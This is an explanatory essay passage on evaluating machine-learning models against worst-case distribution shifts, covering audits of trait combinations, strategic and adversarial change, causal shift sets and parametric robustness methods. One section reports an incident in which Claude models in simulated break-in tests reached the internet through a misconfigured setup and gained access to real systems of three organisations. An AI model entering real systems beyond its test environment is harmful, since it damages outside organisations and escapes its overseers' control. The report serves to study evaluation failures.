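Searching many combinations also produces false alarms. In *LLM GerryMandering*, Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) built 150 artificial data sets in which each personal trait affected a language model's answers separately and combinations had no extra effect. A common audit rule flags a combination when its answers lie further from the average than the answers for either trait alone. This rule wrongly flagged an average of 66.1 of the 738 combinations in each data set, while a test that first added up the separate effects flagged an average of 0.09. In audits of 13 real models, the additive test flagged 3.0% of combinations, compared with 7.1% for the common rule under the same statistical safeguards. These false alarms are about whether two traits interact, but two separate biases can still add up to serious harm for people who face both, and a worst-case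 test should count that harm.

Small groups remain a difficulty. As *humancompatible.detect* (2025) notes, the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of attributes, while the data for each combination shrink. In *Beyond Demographic Balance* (2026), a study of models that predict hospital deaths, the share of deaths that a model caught ranged from 33% to 100% across 30 combinations of ethnicity, gender and insurance, partly because some groups were tiny. Its main comparison includes only groups with at least 100 patients and five deaths. In *meval* (2025), a software toolbox for this kind of analysis, the user sets a minimum group size and a maximum number of attributes to combine. These limits also restrict the test, but they have the advantage that anyone can read them.

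### Natural, strategic and hostile change

How plausible a worst case is depends on who or what causes the shift. When a population ages or a clinic buys a new scanner, nobody chose the change to make the model fail. Such changes can be large, but an evaluator can usually rule out any shift that would have to track the model's individual errors. Testing against a narrow set of shifts is most useful in this setting.

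Strategic change comes from the people whom a model scores. Researchers who study strategic classification assume, in the summary that *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) gives, that a person with features x changes them to whatever x′ maximises

f(x′) − c(x, x′)

where f is the model's score and c is the cost of the change. These people want a better score, and whether the model then makes an error is of no interest to them. The set should therefore contain shifts towards features that raise the score, as far as people can afford them.

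The set of shifts to test also depends on whether people respond to the model by gaming it or by improving. A loan applicant who makes extra phone calls because a lender's model rewards them is no more likely to repay. The features change but the outcome doesn't, so the earlier relation between them no longer holds, and the evaluator has to include a conditional shift. An applicant who learns to manage money better changes both the features and the outcome. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) models this second case as a change in the distribution of the features that leaves their relation to the outcome fixed.

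People do change their behavior in response to models. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) reports a field experiment in Kenya in which some participants were offered up to 1,000 shillings if an app classified them as high-income from their phone use. Decision rules that accounted for how hard manipulation was were more accurate than standard ones. People may also respond to what they merely believe about a model. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports twelve studies with 13,342 participants, which found that people present themselves as more analytical when they think an AI will assess them. In one experiment with 513 people, the average rating for an analytical approach was 6.00 out of 7 under AI assessment and 5.59 under human assessment. The participants had no information about what the AI valued, so an evaluator who looked only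 at a model's formula could get the direction of the shift wrong.

The shift can also depend on which model is deployed. *Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of traffic forecasts, which change the traffic they predict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of later work, writes D(θ) for the distribution after a model with parameters θ is deployed. Applicants will work on whichever features the deployed model rewards, so two candidate models may need different shift sets.

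When the shift comes from an adversary looking for the model's failures, the worst case is the one to expect. A spam filter that misses one message in fifty on its test data may miss nearly every message from a spammer who has learned which ones get through. An evaluator who tests only typical shifts will then report an error rate that the attacker has an incentive to push higher.

The set of shifts to test still has limits, which depend on what the attacker can do. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found that nearly all the papers they surveyed on defending models against altered inputs allowed the attacker only a small change to a given input. They could find no convincing real case in which an attacker had to keep the change imperceptible. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over.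 A pirate who streams a boxing match has to keep the fight watchable but can visibly crop the picture, and a spammer can compose an image from scratch. Reweighting the test data cannot add such inputs if the data don't already contain them, so an evaluation that is unrestricted in the statistical sense can still omit inputs that an attacker could use.

Gilmer and colleagues also consider whether the attacker or the evaluator moves first. If attackers choose a method without regard to the finished model, the evaluator can collect examples of their attacks and measure the loss on those. If attackers can study the model and adapt, the evaluator needs to measure the worst-case loss over everything they can produce.

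### When the fixed condition is the one that changes

Restricting the test means assuming that some shifts won't occur, and that assumption can be false. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes such a case. The company tests its Claude models on simulated break-ins, and it had told the models that they had no internet access. The tests were safe only if the machines were isolated, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing partner left some of them online. After reviewing 141,006 runs, Anthropic identified six in which a model had reached the internet and gained access to real systems, which belonged to three organisations in all. The earliest incidents dated from April, and neither Anthropic nor its partner knew about the misconfiguration until the review in July.

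The same thing can happen to a statistical bound. If a hospital changes how it codes diagnoses, a bound that relies on the coding staying the same no longer applies, even if the evaluator computed it carefully.

But unrestricted reweighting doesn't protect against this kind of surprise, because it can't add a machine with internet access to data that contain only isolated machines. The 2024 paper by Li and colleagues extends their measure to a much wider family of shifts, but even that family excludes any distribution that gives weight to something impossible under the test distribution. An evaluator who doesn't restrict the test is therefore still assuming that deployment will contain nothing that was impossible under the test distribution, usually without writing that assumption down.

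Once someone writes down an assumption, other people can check it. Anthropic says that validating every route to the internet before the tests and monitoring the logs during them would have helped expose the problem sooner. An evaluator with data from several sites or years can check a statistical restriction in a similar way.

### A decision procedure

It makes sense to run the broad test first, because the result sometimes makes a restriction unnecessary. When the narrow set lies inside the broad one, the worst-case loss over the narrow set can't be higher. A model that passes the broad test therefore passes the narrow one, so the results differ only if a model fails the broad test and passes the narrow one. The evaluator has to defend a restriction only in that case. This happened with Classifier A in the hospital example when the hospital tested subpopulations of one half.

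The evaluator then asks what could cause a shift beyond the narrow set. If the only plausible causes are natural, the evaluator can weigh the consequences. If patients or staff could benefit from changing the model's inputs, the narrow set has to include those changes for its result to be meaningful. If attackers could change the inputs, both sets have to cover the inputs they can make, and the decision should depend on the worst case over those inputs. If the hospital is concerned about patients it already treats, the probability of a shift doesn't matter, and the set should include every recorded trait that might identify a badly served group large enough to measure.

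For natural change, the decision depends on what each mistake would cost. Let M be the cost of using a model that then fails, F the cost of rejecting a model that would have done well, and q the probability that a damaging shift outside the narrow set occurs. Rejection has the lower expected cost when qM is greater than (1 − q)F, which is the same as

q > F / (F + M)

If using a model that fails is 50 times as harmful as rejecting a sound one, the hospital should use the model only if it is at least 98% sure that no shift that would make it fail will occur. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, it needs to be only 50% sure. The rule comes from elementary decision theory, and the figures are illustrative. Rejecting a sound model is rarely harmless, because the hospital keeps its current way of making diagnoses, which has errors of its own.

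Often nobody can estimate q even roughly. The evaluator should then report both the broad and narrow results and state the restriction that separates them, so that readers who doubt the restriction can use the broad result. The evaluator should also report both when errors have different consequences for different readers, as they may for a regulator and a hospital, or when the restriction changes the ranking of the models, as it did for classifiers A and B. Because the unrestricted ranking of A and B only reflects their accuracy, the hospital should use the narrow result to choose between them if the shift it expects is a change in the mix of patients.

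## Choosing which parts of the data may change

An evaluator who restricts the test has to specify which variables may change. A hospital might expect its doctors to order more blood tests next year but have no reason to expect older patients. The shift set should then include changes in test ordering and exclude changes in age. Limiting only the overall size of the shift would allow both.

Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, give a general way to write such a restriction. The evaluator sorts all the recorded variables, including the outcome, into three sets. Z holds the variables whose distribution must stay as it is in the test data. W holds the variables whose distribution may change among cases with the same Z, and V holds everything else. The joint distribution is then a product,

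P(Z) × P(W | Z) × P(V | W, Z)

and the shift set contains every distribution that replaces P(W | Z) with some Q(W | Z), up to a limit on size, and leaves the other two factors alone. For changes in test ordering, W records whether the doctor ordered the test, and Z contains the patient information that doctors use to decide. If Z is empty and W contains all the inputs, the result is the shift in inputs that Duchi and colleagues studied. If W contains every variable, the evaluation is unrestricted.

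The distribution of V can change even though the way V depends on W and Z stays fixed. For instance, test results belong in V, and a hospital that orders more tests will have more results. A variable whose distribution has to stay fixed must therefore go in Z.

### Using a causal diagram

A causal diagram, in which arrows run to each variable from its direct causes, helps the evaluator decide which parts of the data may change. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) attributes every shift to a change in one of two kinds of mechanism: the marginal distribution of a variable that has no causes in the diagram, or the conditional distribution of a variable given its direct causes. The evaluator can consider what could alter the mechanism for each variable. For example, the age distribution changes if the hospital starts to serve another district, and a new guideline changes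 how test orders depend on a patient's condition. The diagram should also include software, because a failed processing job that fills a column with missing values changes that column's conditional distribution even though the patients are the same.

The evaluator often wants to know what would happen if the hospital adopted a different testing policy. Reweighting isn't always enough to find out, because it uses patients who went untested in the past to represent those who would go untested under the new policy, and the two groups may differ.

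In an illustrative example, a model is wrong for 35% of patients who had a test and 35% of those who did not, with half the patients in each group. Reweighting the data to change the proportion of patients tested leaves the error at 35%. But doctors order the test for all the hard cases and no others, and without the result the model would get 60% of those cases wrong. If the hospital stopped testing, the overall error would rise to 47.5%. This increase can't be estimated from the data because they contain no hard cases without a test.

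Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that replacing P(W | Z) is equivalent to changing the policy that produces W if the variables have no unrecorded common causes and Z contains every variable that is not a consequence of W. In the example, Z would have to include whatever makes a case hard. It may also include variables that doctors ignore, if they come before the test order in the causal sequence, but it must not include the test's result. The proof extends to diagrams with unrecorded common causes if the variables in Z can account for those causes' influence on W.

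### An example with two age groups

Suppose half of a hospital's patients are young and half are old, and doctors test half of each group. A diagnostic model is wrong for 5% of young patients with a test and 10% of young patients without one. For old patients, the figures are 20% and 50%. The average error is 21.25%. The table shows the highest error on any half and any quarter of the patients under different restrictions. (The example and its arithmetic come from no published study.)

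| What may change | Worst half | Worst quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Anything | 42.5% | 85% |
| Age and testing | 35% | 50% |
| Testing, with age fixed | 30% | 30% |

When age and testing may both change, the worst half consists of all the old patients. Half of them had a test, as before, so the evaluation measures the effect of a change in age rather than the change in testing that the hospital wanted to know about. With age in Z, the subpopulation must contain as many young patients as old ones. The worst subpopulation is then everyone without a test, and its error is 30%, the average of 10% and 50%. A smaller subpopulation can't have a higher error, because this one already excludes everyone with a test. If the causal condition holds, no change in the testing rates of the two groups can therefore push the error above 30%.

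Leaving age in V would not have kept the age mix fixed. Suppose doctors tested three quarters of the young patients and a quarter of the old. If the adversary could select patients only by whether they were tested, the worst half would again be all the untested patients, but three quarters of them would be old and the error would be 40%. With age in Z, the error would be 28.75%.

### Estimating the worst-case loss

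Real data contain too many combinations of W and Z for a table like this, so the evaluator has to estimate the expected loss for each combination. Call it μ(W, Z), and let h(W, Z) be the fraction of cases with those values that a subpopulation includes. For subpopulations of share s, the worst-case loss is

sup over h of E_P[h(W, Z) μ(W, Z)] / s

where h lies between 0 and 1 and satisfies

E_P[h(W, Z) | Z] = s for every value of Z

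This constraint preserves the distribution of Z, because the subpopulation includes the same fraction of cases at every value of Z. It also limits the size of the shift, because among cases with the same Z, no value of W can become more than 1/s times as common as before.

For each value of Z, the adversary takes the cases with the highest μ, down to a cut-off η(Z) that leaves a fraction s above it. The average loss of those cases is the cut-off plus their average excess over it. This leads to the dual form,

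inf over η of E_P[η(Z) + max(μ(W, Z) − η(Z), 0) / s]

The formula takes a minimum because no other cut-off gives a lower value. The best η(Z) is a conditional quantile, the value that μ exceeds in a fraction s of the cases with that Z. In the two-age example with s = 1/2, a cut-off of 5% for the young gives 5 + 2 × (½ × 5) = 10%, and a cut-off of 20% for the old gives 20 + 2 × (½ × 30) = 50%. These average to the 30% found above.

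Subbaswamy and colleagues estimate the worst-case loss from data in five steps:

1. Split the test data into several equal parts, or folds.
2. For each fold, use the other folds to train a model that predicts the loss from W and Z. Its predictions are the estimates of μ.
3. On those same other folds, use quantile regression to predict the cut-off η from Z alone.
4. Apply both models to the fold left out, and set h to 1 for each case whose predicted loss is above its cut-off and to 0 for the rest.
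5. Average the following quantity over all cases:

η + max(μ − η, 0) / s + h × (observed loss − μ) / s

Fitting on some folds and predicting on another, called cross-fitting, prevents a case's own loss from influencing its prediction. The last term in the average corrects for errors in the predicted losses, like Li and colleagues' correction. For a selected case, μ cancels and leaves η + (observed loss − η)/s. The predictions therefore determine which cases are selected, but each selected case contributes according to its observed loss. Prediction errors matter mainly when they put a case on the wrong side of the cut-off, which has little effect if the case is close to it.

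With N cases, the estimate's error again shrinks at the usual 1/√N rate as long as the errors of both models shrink slightly faster than N^(−1/3), and the evaluator can compute an ordinary confidence interval. These results assume that both models converge on the truth, so a badly chosen model for the loss can still give a wrong answer.

When a variable has only a few values, many cases tie at the cut-off. In the two-age example, to form a subpopulation of three quarters, the adversary must select everyone without a test and half of those with one, but no cut-off can select half of a tied group. Subbaswamy and colleagues break the ties by adding a random number between 0 and a tiny ε to each predicted loss, which changes the worst-case loss by at most ε.

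Loss is harder to estimate for small subpopulations. The variance of the estimate grows as s shrinks, and a model that smooths its predictions may average out very high losses on rare cases, making the estimate too optimistic.

### Test ordering at two hospitals

Subbaswamy and colleagues tried the method on models that diagnose sepsis. Their data covered 278,947 emergency-department visits over four years at one hospital, A, and 2.1% of the visits involved sepsis. They kept 10,000 patients for the evaluation. W recorded which laboratory tests doctors had ordered, and Z contained sepsis status, age and gender. The loss was 1 for a wrong diagnosis and 0 for a right one.

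The first comparison test let the distribution of all the model's inputs change. At a share of 60%, its worst subpopulation had a substantially different age distribution from the hospital's. When only clinicians' test ordering could change, the age distribution stayed the same.

They then compared two random forests trained on the same records, one in the ordinary way and one with the patients reweighted so that test orders were roughly unrelated to sepsis status and demographics. This reweighting should make a model less dependent on ordering habits. The reweighted model's performance fell less as the subpopulation shrank, although the difference was statistically significant only at shares of 10% or less. The ordinary model still beat qSOFA, a simple warning score in common use, on the ordinary model's own worst subpopulations at every share. The correlation between having sepsis and having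 a test fell as those subpopulations shrank, so the ordinary model is weakest in hospitals that test widely instead of selectively.

A second hospital in the same network, B, provided a check. Its doctors ordered the test for 23% of patients, compared with 11% at A, though the two hospitals had very similar age distributions. When the worst subpopulation made up 39% of A's patients, its ordering rate was also 23%. The estimated accuracy for that subpopulation was close to the accuracy observed at B, which was well inside the estimate's 95% confidence interval.

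This result is encouraging, but it comes from one model at one new hospital, and the 39% share came from B's known ordering rate. Sepsis prevalence also differed between the hospitals (2.8% in B), but the shift set held it at A's level. Interpreting the shift as a change in testing policy is also open to question, because the study treats test orders as depending on sepsis status and demographics. If doctors also respond to a patient's temperature or heart rate, reweighting by test orders changes the mix of those signs too.

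Accuracy can also be misleading when a disease is rare. A model that never diagnosed sepsis would be 97.9% accurate at hospital A. Because Z fixes the share of patients with sepsis, no change in test ordering could lower that figure, so this useless model would appear stable. An evaluator should choose a loss that counts missed cases heavily before comparing models.

### Decomposing an earlier loss of performance

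Past data can help an evaluator choose the split. If a model has already done worse at a new site, the evaluator can estimate how much of the drop came from a change in the inputs X and how much from a change in the outcome Y given those inputs. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) gives a method for this.

Let P be the old distribution and Q the new one, and let μ_P(x) and μ_Q(x) be the model's expected loss at input x under each. The two functions can be compared only at inputs that occur in both places. Cai and colleagues therefore construct a common input distribution C, which gives the most weight to inputs that are frequent in both. The increase in loss from P to Q is then the sum of three differences:

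- E_C[μ_P] − E_P[μ_P], the effect of moving from the old inputs to the common ones
- E_C[μ_Q − μ_P], the effect of the change in Y given X
- E_Q[μ_Q] − E_C[μ_Q], the effect of moving from the common inputs to the new ones

To estimate the averages over C, the evaluator trains a classifier to tell from the inputs alone whether a case is old or new. If the two data sets are the same size, the evaluator weights each old case by the classifier's probability that it is new, and each new case by the probability that it is old. Cases that the classifier confidently and correctly identifies therefore get little weight.

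Cai and colleagues tested this on a model that predicts employment from US census data. They trained it on data from West Virginia and left out education. Its accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland, where people tend to have more education. The change in Y given X accounted for 6.3 percentage points of the drop, and the two input terms for 0.8 and 1.4, with standard errors of around one point. When they added education and retrained the model on West Virginia data, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

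For the original model, a shift set that allowed only the recorded inputs to change would have excluded the change that accounted for about three quarters of the loss. But that change partly reflected a difference in education between the states, which becomes a change in inputs once education is recorded. Whether a shift counts as marginal or conditional therefore depends on which variables the evaluator includes.

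The same point holds when the variables are features learned by a model. Cai and colleagues compared two satellite-image classifiers, using each network's internal features in place of X. With ordinary training, changes in the features accounted for about 7.4 points of lost accuracy, and changes in the outcome given the features accounted for almost none. The second network was trained with DANN, a method that trains features to look alike in old and new data. Changes in its features accounted for only 1.7 points, but changes in the outcome given the features accounted for 5.3, so the total loss was nearly the same. An evaluator who had seen only the first decomposition might have held the outcome given the features fixed, even though changes in that relation caused most of the second network's loss.

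The decomposition needs outcomes from both places and inputs that overlap. Its middle term is an average, so gains on some inputs can offset losses on others. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) looks for these uneven effects and tests which variables could explain them. It can't try every combination, so it tests a limited list of candidates, and an expert must still verify the cause.

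### Testing which variables moved

Decomposing a loss shows only the changes that mattered to one model. To choose a shift set for several models, an evaluator may want to know which variables moved at all. Avery, Pendse and Jensen (2025), in *Uncertainty Sets for Distributionally Robust Bandits Using Structural Equation Models*, use conditional independence tests for this. (A bandit here is a decision rule that picks an action for each case and receives a reward.)

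The evaluator pools data from two sites and adds a column B that records which site each case came from. For each variable, the evaluator then checks whether B still helps predict it once its direct causes are known. If so, the variable's mechanism differs between the sites, and the variable belongs in W. If test orders differ only because one hospital has older patients, B doesn't help predict them once age is known, so age belongs in W and test orders don't.

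In a simulation with three inputs and a reward, Avery and colleagues changed the mechanisms of two inputs and the reward, and the tests flagged exactly those three variables. On records from a study of voter turnout in Michigan cities, the tests flagged the reward, household size, year of birth, sex and turnout in three earlier primaries. Part of the shift in the reward was built in, because the reward included a simulated printing cost that differed by city.

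With thousands of people per city, even a small difference between cities can be statistically significant, so a test of this kind may put nearly every variable in W. If the samples are small, the test can miss variables that do differ. A variable that was stable across past sites may also still change at the next one.

The tests also depend on the causal diagram. If the diagram omits age as a cause of test orders, an older population will make test ordering appear to have changed. Avery and colleagues repeated their voting analysis with a diagram learned without background knowledge, and the tests flagged one more variable, turnout in the 2000 general election.

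Their restricted set gave much more useful results than an ordinary one. In the simulation, rewards ran from 0 to 1, but a shift set limited only by KL divergence gave an average worst-case reward of −86, and one with separate KL limits for inputs and rewards gave −35. The restricted set came very close to the true worst case, and it still did better than both KL sets when the diagram was wrong. The improvement came partly from other parts of the design, since the set also limited each change to a linear form and to the range seen in training, and the simulated test data stayed within that range.

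### Images and text

Photographs and paragraphs don't come with columns that an evaluator can sort into Z and W. In *Mandoline* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2021), users write slicing functions, short rules that assign each case to a group, and the groups then serve as variables. A rule might mark reviews that contain the word "not", or photographs that are blurry.

Mandoline estimates a model's accuracy in a new setting from labelled test data and unlabelled data from that setting. It compares how common the slices are in each dataset and reweights the labelled cases accordingly. It is not a worst-case method, but it shows how well a handful of hand-written variables can represent a shift. Chen and colleagues raised the share of blurry images in a set of face photographs from 1% to 30%. With blur as the only slice, Mandoline estimated a network's new accuracy with an average error of 0.16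 percentage points, compared with 0.53 for the best method that used the image features.

Blur was the only shift in that experiment, and users rarely know in advance exactly what will change. In a harder test, models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the new data consisted entirely of pairs in which the second sentence reuses words from the first. With a slice for that overlap alone, the estimated accuracy was off by an average of 16.9 points. Adding a rough rule for pairs where the second sentence does not follow cut the error to 11.8, slices for sentence structure cut it to 6.9, and slices for the model's uncertainty cut it to 5.9. A final slice cut it to 0.6, but defining that slice required a classifier trained to distinguish the old data from the new. Someone preparing for an unknown shift has no new data to train such a classifier, so 5.9 is a fairer guide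 to the error achievable with slices chosen in advance.

Slices based on uncertainty also need care in a worst-case test. An adversary who can reweight cases by the model's confidence can put more weight on those the model is likely to get wrong, much as an unrestricted adversary does.

Chen and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error that includes a term for properties the user failed to list. This term measures how much those properties shift among cases in the same slices, and more data do not shrink it. They also assume that the relationship between the full input and the outcome stays the same, so slices do not protect against a change in, for example, what counts as a toxic comment.

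### When the split is wrong

If a variable in Z does change, the actual loss can exceed the calculated worst case. Suppose the hospital in the two-age example holds age fixed and reports that the error can't go above 30%. A care home then opens nearby, and 90% of the patients are now old. The error rises to 32.25%, even though doctors test the same share of each group as before. If they also stop testing, it reaches 46%.

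Letting a variable change when it will stay fixed is a milder mistake, because moving it from Z to W with s unchanged only makes the test broader. An evaluator who is unsure about age can compute the result both ways. Here the gap for the worst half is 30% or 35%, depending on the assumption about age.

Unrecorded variables are a harder problem, because the evaluator can't put them in Z or W. If the census data lack a column for education, a set of shifts built from those data covers a shift in education only to the extent that other columns track it. The best remedy is to collect the variable, as Cai and colleagues did. They note that this can cost less than gathering enough new data to retrain a model at every site.

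If that is impossible, the evaluator could put all the recorded inputs in Z and the outcome in W, which allows for any hidden cause that changes the outcome given the inputs. But this can undo the benefit of restricting the test. If age and testing are the only inputs to the hospital's model, the worst half then has an error of 42.5%, the same as when anything may change, because the adversary can double the weight of the errors within each of the four groups. To be useful, a test that allows for a hidden cause also needs a limit on the form of the conditional change, such as allowing only a few parameters to change.

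## Choosing the form the change may take

An evaluator can choose the right variable to shift and still get a worst case that no hospital would produce. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) shows this with a simulation of laboratory testing. Half of the simulated patients are sick. Doctors order a test for 73% of the sick and 27% of the healthy. Results average 0.5 for sick patients and −0.5 for healthy ones, with a standard deviation of 1. A model diagnoses each patient from whether a doctor ordered the test and, if so, the result. It classifies every untested patient as healthy, because most of them are. It classifies tested patients as sick unless their result is below about −1. It is right for 75% of patients.

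Suppose the evaluator applies the conditional test from the previous section, with disease status in Z and test orders in W. A subpopulation of share s must then include the same fraction s of the sick and of the healthy. If s is below 0.27, the adversary can choose only healthy patients who had a test and sick patients who had none. The worst case is then a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones, where the model misses all the sick patients and wrongly diagnoses 69% of the healthy ones.

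The worst case is not much more plausible for larger subpopulations. With s at one half, doctors test 54% of the healthy and 46% of the sick. With s at 39%, the share that reproduced the second hospital's ordering rate in the sepsis study, they test 69% of the healthy and 31% of the sick. (The paper does not list these rates, but they follow from its formulas.) Putting disease status in Z kept the share of sick patients at one half, as intended. But s limits only how far the testing rates can move, and the adversary moves them in whichever direction does the most harm.

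### Shifts with a few parameters

Thams and colleagues have the evaluator write down the form of the change as well, using a few numbers that a clinician can interpret. Their scale is the log-odds of a probability p, which is ln(p/(1 − p)). In the simulation, the log-odds of a test are −1 for healthy patients and +1 for sick ones. A uniform change in testing adds the same number δ to both:

P_δ(test | Y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(η(Y) + δ)))

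where Y is disease status and η(Y) is the original log-odds. At δ = −2, doctors test about 5% of the healthy and 27% of the sick. At δ = +2, they test about 73% and 95%. Whatever the value of δ, sick patients remain more likely to have a test than healthy ones, so the absurd hospital is no longer in the shift set.

The table compares the weights that the two kinds of shift give to each type of patient. (The error rates and weights follow from the simulation's set-up and are not in the paper.)

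| Patient | Share of patients | Model's error | Weight, worst subpopulation (s below 0.27) | Weight, δ = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, tested | 13.4% | 69% | 3.72 | 0.18 |
| Healthy, untested | 36.6% | 0% | 0 | 1.30 |
| Sick, tested | 36.6% | 7% | 0 | 0.37 |
| Sick, untested | 13.4% | 100% | 3.72 | 2.72 |

A limit on size alone would not have had the same effect. The uniform change at δ = −2 is a shift of about 0.32 nats and raises the error from 25% to 39%. If the two testing rates can move separately, a shift of the same size can raise the error to 56%, by having doctors test 59% of the healthy and 30% of the sick. (This comparison is also not in the paper.)

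The general method covers any variable W whose distribution given Z belongs to a conditional exponential family, meaning that it has the form

P(W | Z) = g(W) exp( η(Z)·T(W) − h(η(Z)) )

Here T(W) is a list of the features of W that matter to the family, g is a fixed function, and h makes the probabilities add up to 1. The parameter η may depend on Z in any way. For a yes-or-no variable, T(W) is W itself, η is the log-odds and h(η) is ln(1 + exp(η)). Every yes-or-no or categorical variable fits this form, so the requirement does not restrict them. Normal, Poisson and gamma distributions also fit, but a continuous variable may follow none of these. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) describes a canonical parametric form for causal models with real-valued variables as an open research question.

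The evaluator then chooses a shift function s(Z; δ), which equals zero when δ is zero, and replaces η(Z) with η(Z) + s(Z; δ). (This s is not the share s of a subpopulation.) Setting s(Z; δ) = δ gives the uniform change, while s(Z; δ) = δ₀ + δ₁Y lets testing of the sick change by a further δ₁. The function can use any variable in Z, including one that doctors currently ignore, such as a patient's insurance. Several variables can shift at once, each with its own function, so an evaluator can combine an older population with a new testing policy.

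Each shift reweights the test data. The weight of a case is the density ratio, its probability under the shifted distribution divided by its probability under the original one:

w_δ = exp( s(Z; δ)·T(W) − h(η(Z) + s(Z; δ)) + h(η(Z)) )

When several variables shift, the weight is the product of their ratios. As in the other restricted tests, the weight doesn't depend on whether the model is right about a particular case.

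### Why log-odds

Measuring changes in log-odds lets a single limit on δ apply sensibly to both rare and common events, though clinicians, who think in percentages, may find the scale strange. Thams and colleagues defend it with two events, one with a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the other 60%. Adding ten percentage points to each would make the rare event a thousand times as common, which is hard to believe, while a rise from 60% to 70% is ordinary. Adding 0.5 to the log-odds raises the first probability to about 1.6 in 10,000 and the second to about 71%.

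The paper also proves that, for a uniform change in a yes-or-no variable, each achievable overall rate corresponds to exactly one δ. A clinician can therefore say that testing might fall from 20% of patients to 15%, and the evaluator can find the matching δ by binary search.

The scale of the change also needs thought when variables are continuous. Suppose a measurement has a variance of 1 in one group of patients and 0.001 in another. Raising both averages by 1 shifts the first group by one standard deviation, which is modest, but shifts the second by about 32. The evaluator can instead make the change proportional to each group's variance, so that the averages rise by 1 and 0.001.

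### Tightening the set round by round

The evaluator rarely knows the right limits on δ at the start, so Thams and colleagues propose finding them by trial. The evaluator searches a broad set of shifts for the worst one, then shows domain experts the resulting loss and a plain description of the shift, such as the testing rates among sick and healthy patients. If the experts find the shift unrealistic, the evaluator tightens the limits or simplifies the shift function and searches again.

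Thams and colleagues go through three rounds with the shift function δ₀ + δ₁Y. (The testing rates in the last row are calculated here from the limits they give.)

| Limits on the shift | Testing in the worst case | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | All healthy patients, no sick ones | 16% |
| δ₁ between −1 and 1 | Nobody | 50% |
| δ₁ = 0, δ₀ between −1.05 and 1.05 | 11% of the healthy, 49% of the sick | 69% |

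They reject the reversed testing policy and limit δ₁, so that the relative chance of a test for sick and healthy patients cannot change much. The search then finds a hospital that does no laboratory testing, which they also consider unrealistic. Finally, they allow only a uniform change and don't let the overall testing rate fall from 50% to below 30%. The worst case is then a hospital that tests fewer patients of both kinds, where the model's accuracy is 69%, not far below its original 75%.

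The evaluator doesn't have this control with subpopulations, because only the share s can be adjusted. But Thams and colleagues made the experts' judgements in this demonstration themselves, so it doesn't show whether real clinicians would agree on where to stop, or whether two groups of them would set similar limits.

The experts also see only the shift that is worst for the chosen loss. In *Decision-Focused Evaluation of Worst-Case Distribution Shift*, Ren, Byun and Wilder (2024) studied models that help allocate a limited resource among people. On real data, the worst shift by one measure of performance often differed considerably from the worst shift by another. An evaluator who cares about both overall errors and missed cases should therefore search for the worst shift for each separately and show the experts both results.

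### The precursor in linear models

The idea of limiting both the form and the strength of a causal change comes from work on training. In *Anchor regression*, Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018) study linear causal models in which an outside variable, the anchor, such as the hospital or the batch of an experiment, moves the data. A shift adds a fixed amount to one or more variables, and the change passes to everything that depends on them.

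In their example, the anchor A is +1 or −1, and H is a hidden variable that affects both the input X and the outcome Y:

X = A + H + noise, and Y = X + 2H + noise

All the noise terms and H have a variance of 1. The causal effect of X on Y is 1, but ordinary regression gives a slope of 1.67, because a high X is also a sign of a high H. A shift replaces A with some value v. The table gives the average squared error of three slopes. (The paper plots errors of this kind, and the exact values here follow from its equations.)

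| Slope | No shift (v = 0) | v = 1.8 | Worst case, v² up to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.67 (ordinary regression) | 3.22 | 4.66 | 5.44 |
| 1.29 (anchor regression) | 4.02 | 4.29 | 4.43 |
| 1.00 (causal effect) | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The causal slope has the same error however large the shift, so it is the best choice if v can be anything. It is a poor choice if v² can't exceed 5, and Rothenhäusler and colleagues call a slope chosen for too large a set of shifts "unnecessarily conservative". Anchor regression finds the best slope for a given limit. It splits the prediction error into a part that the anchor explains and a remainder, multiplies the squared size of the explained part by a number γ, adds the squared size of the remainder, and minimises the sum. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that this sum equals the worst-case squared error over shifts in the directions in which the anchor already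 moves the data, where γ limits the squared strength of the shifts relative to the original data. In the example γ is 5.

*Regularizing towards Causal Invariance* (2021) extends the guarantee to cases where the analyst has only noisy measurements of the anchor, and lets the user specify which shifts to guard against. Thams and colleagues apply the idea to non-linear systems and use it to evaluate a finished model rather than to train one.

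The same trade-off appears in another of their simulations, where age also affects disease. Changes in test ordering do not affect the performance of a model that uses age alone. A fuller model that also uses test orders and results performs worse than the age-only model if testing falls drastically, but better over a wide range of testing rates. When the uniform change stays between −1.5 and 1.5, the fuller model has the lower worst-case loss. An evaluator who allowed every testing policy could have rejected the fuller model because of a drop in testing that would never happen.

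### Estimating the loss under a shift

For a given δ, the evaluator can estimate the loss by importance sampling, which multiplies each recorded loss by its density ratio and averages the results. This works well when the shifting variable is binary, such as whether a test was ordered, as simulations by Thams and colleagues confirm. When the variable is continuous, a few cases can receive nearly all the weight.

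They give the example of a normally distributed variable with a standard deviation of 1, whose average moves by δ. If the loss is the variable itself, the variance of the importance-sampling estimate from n cases is

( (1 + 4δ²) exp(δ²) − δ² ) / n

This is 12.6/n at δ = 1 and about 300,000/n at δ = 3, so the evaluator would need more than 20,000 times as much data to get the same precision at δ = 3.

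Finding the worst δ is even harder because the loss can have several peaks as δ varies, and no known efficient method always finds the highest one. A search over noisy estimates also tends to pick a δ whose estimated loss is high by chance.

Thams and colleagues therefore approximate the loss near δ = 0 by a quadratic function:

E_δ[loss] ≈ E[loss] + δ·G + ½ δ·Hδ

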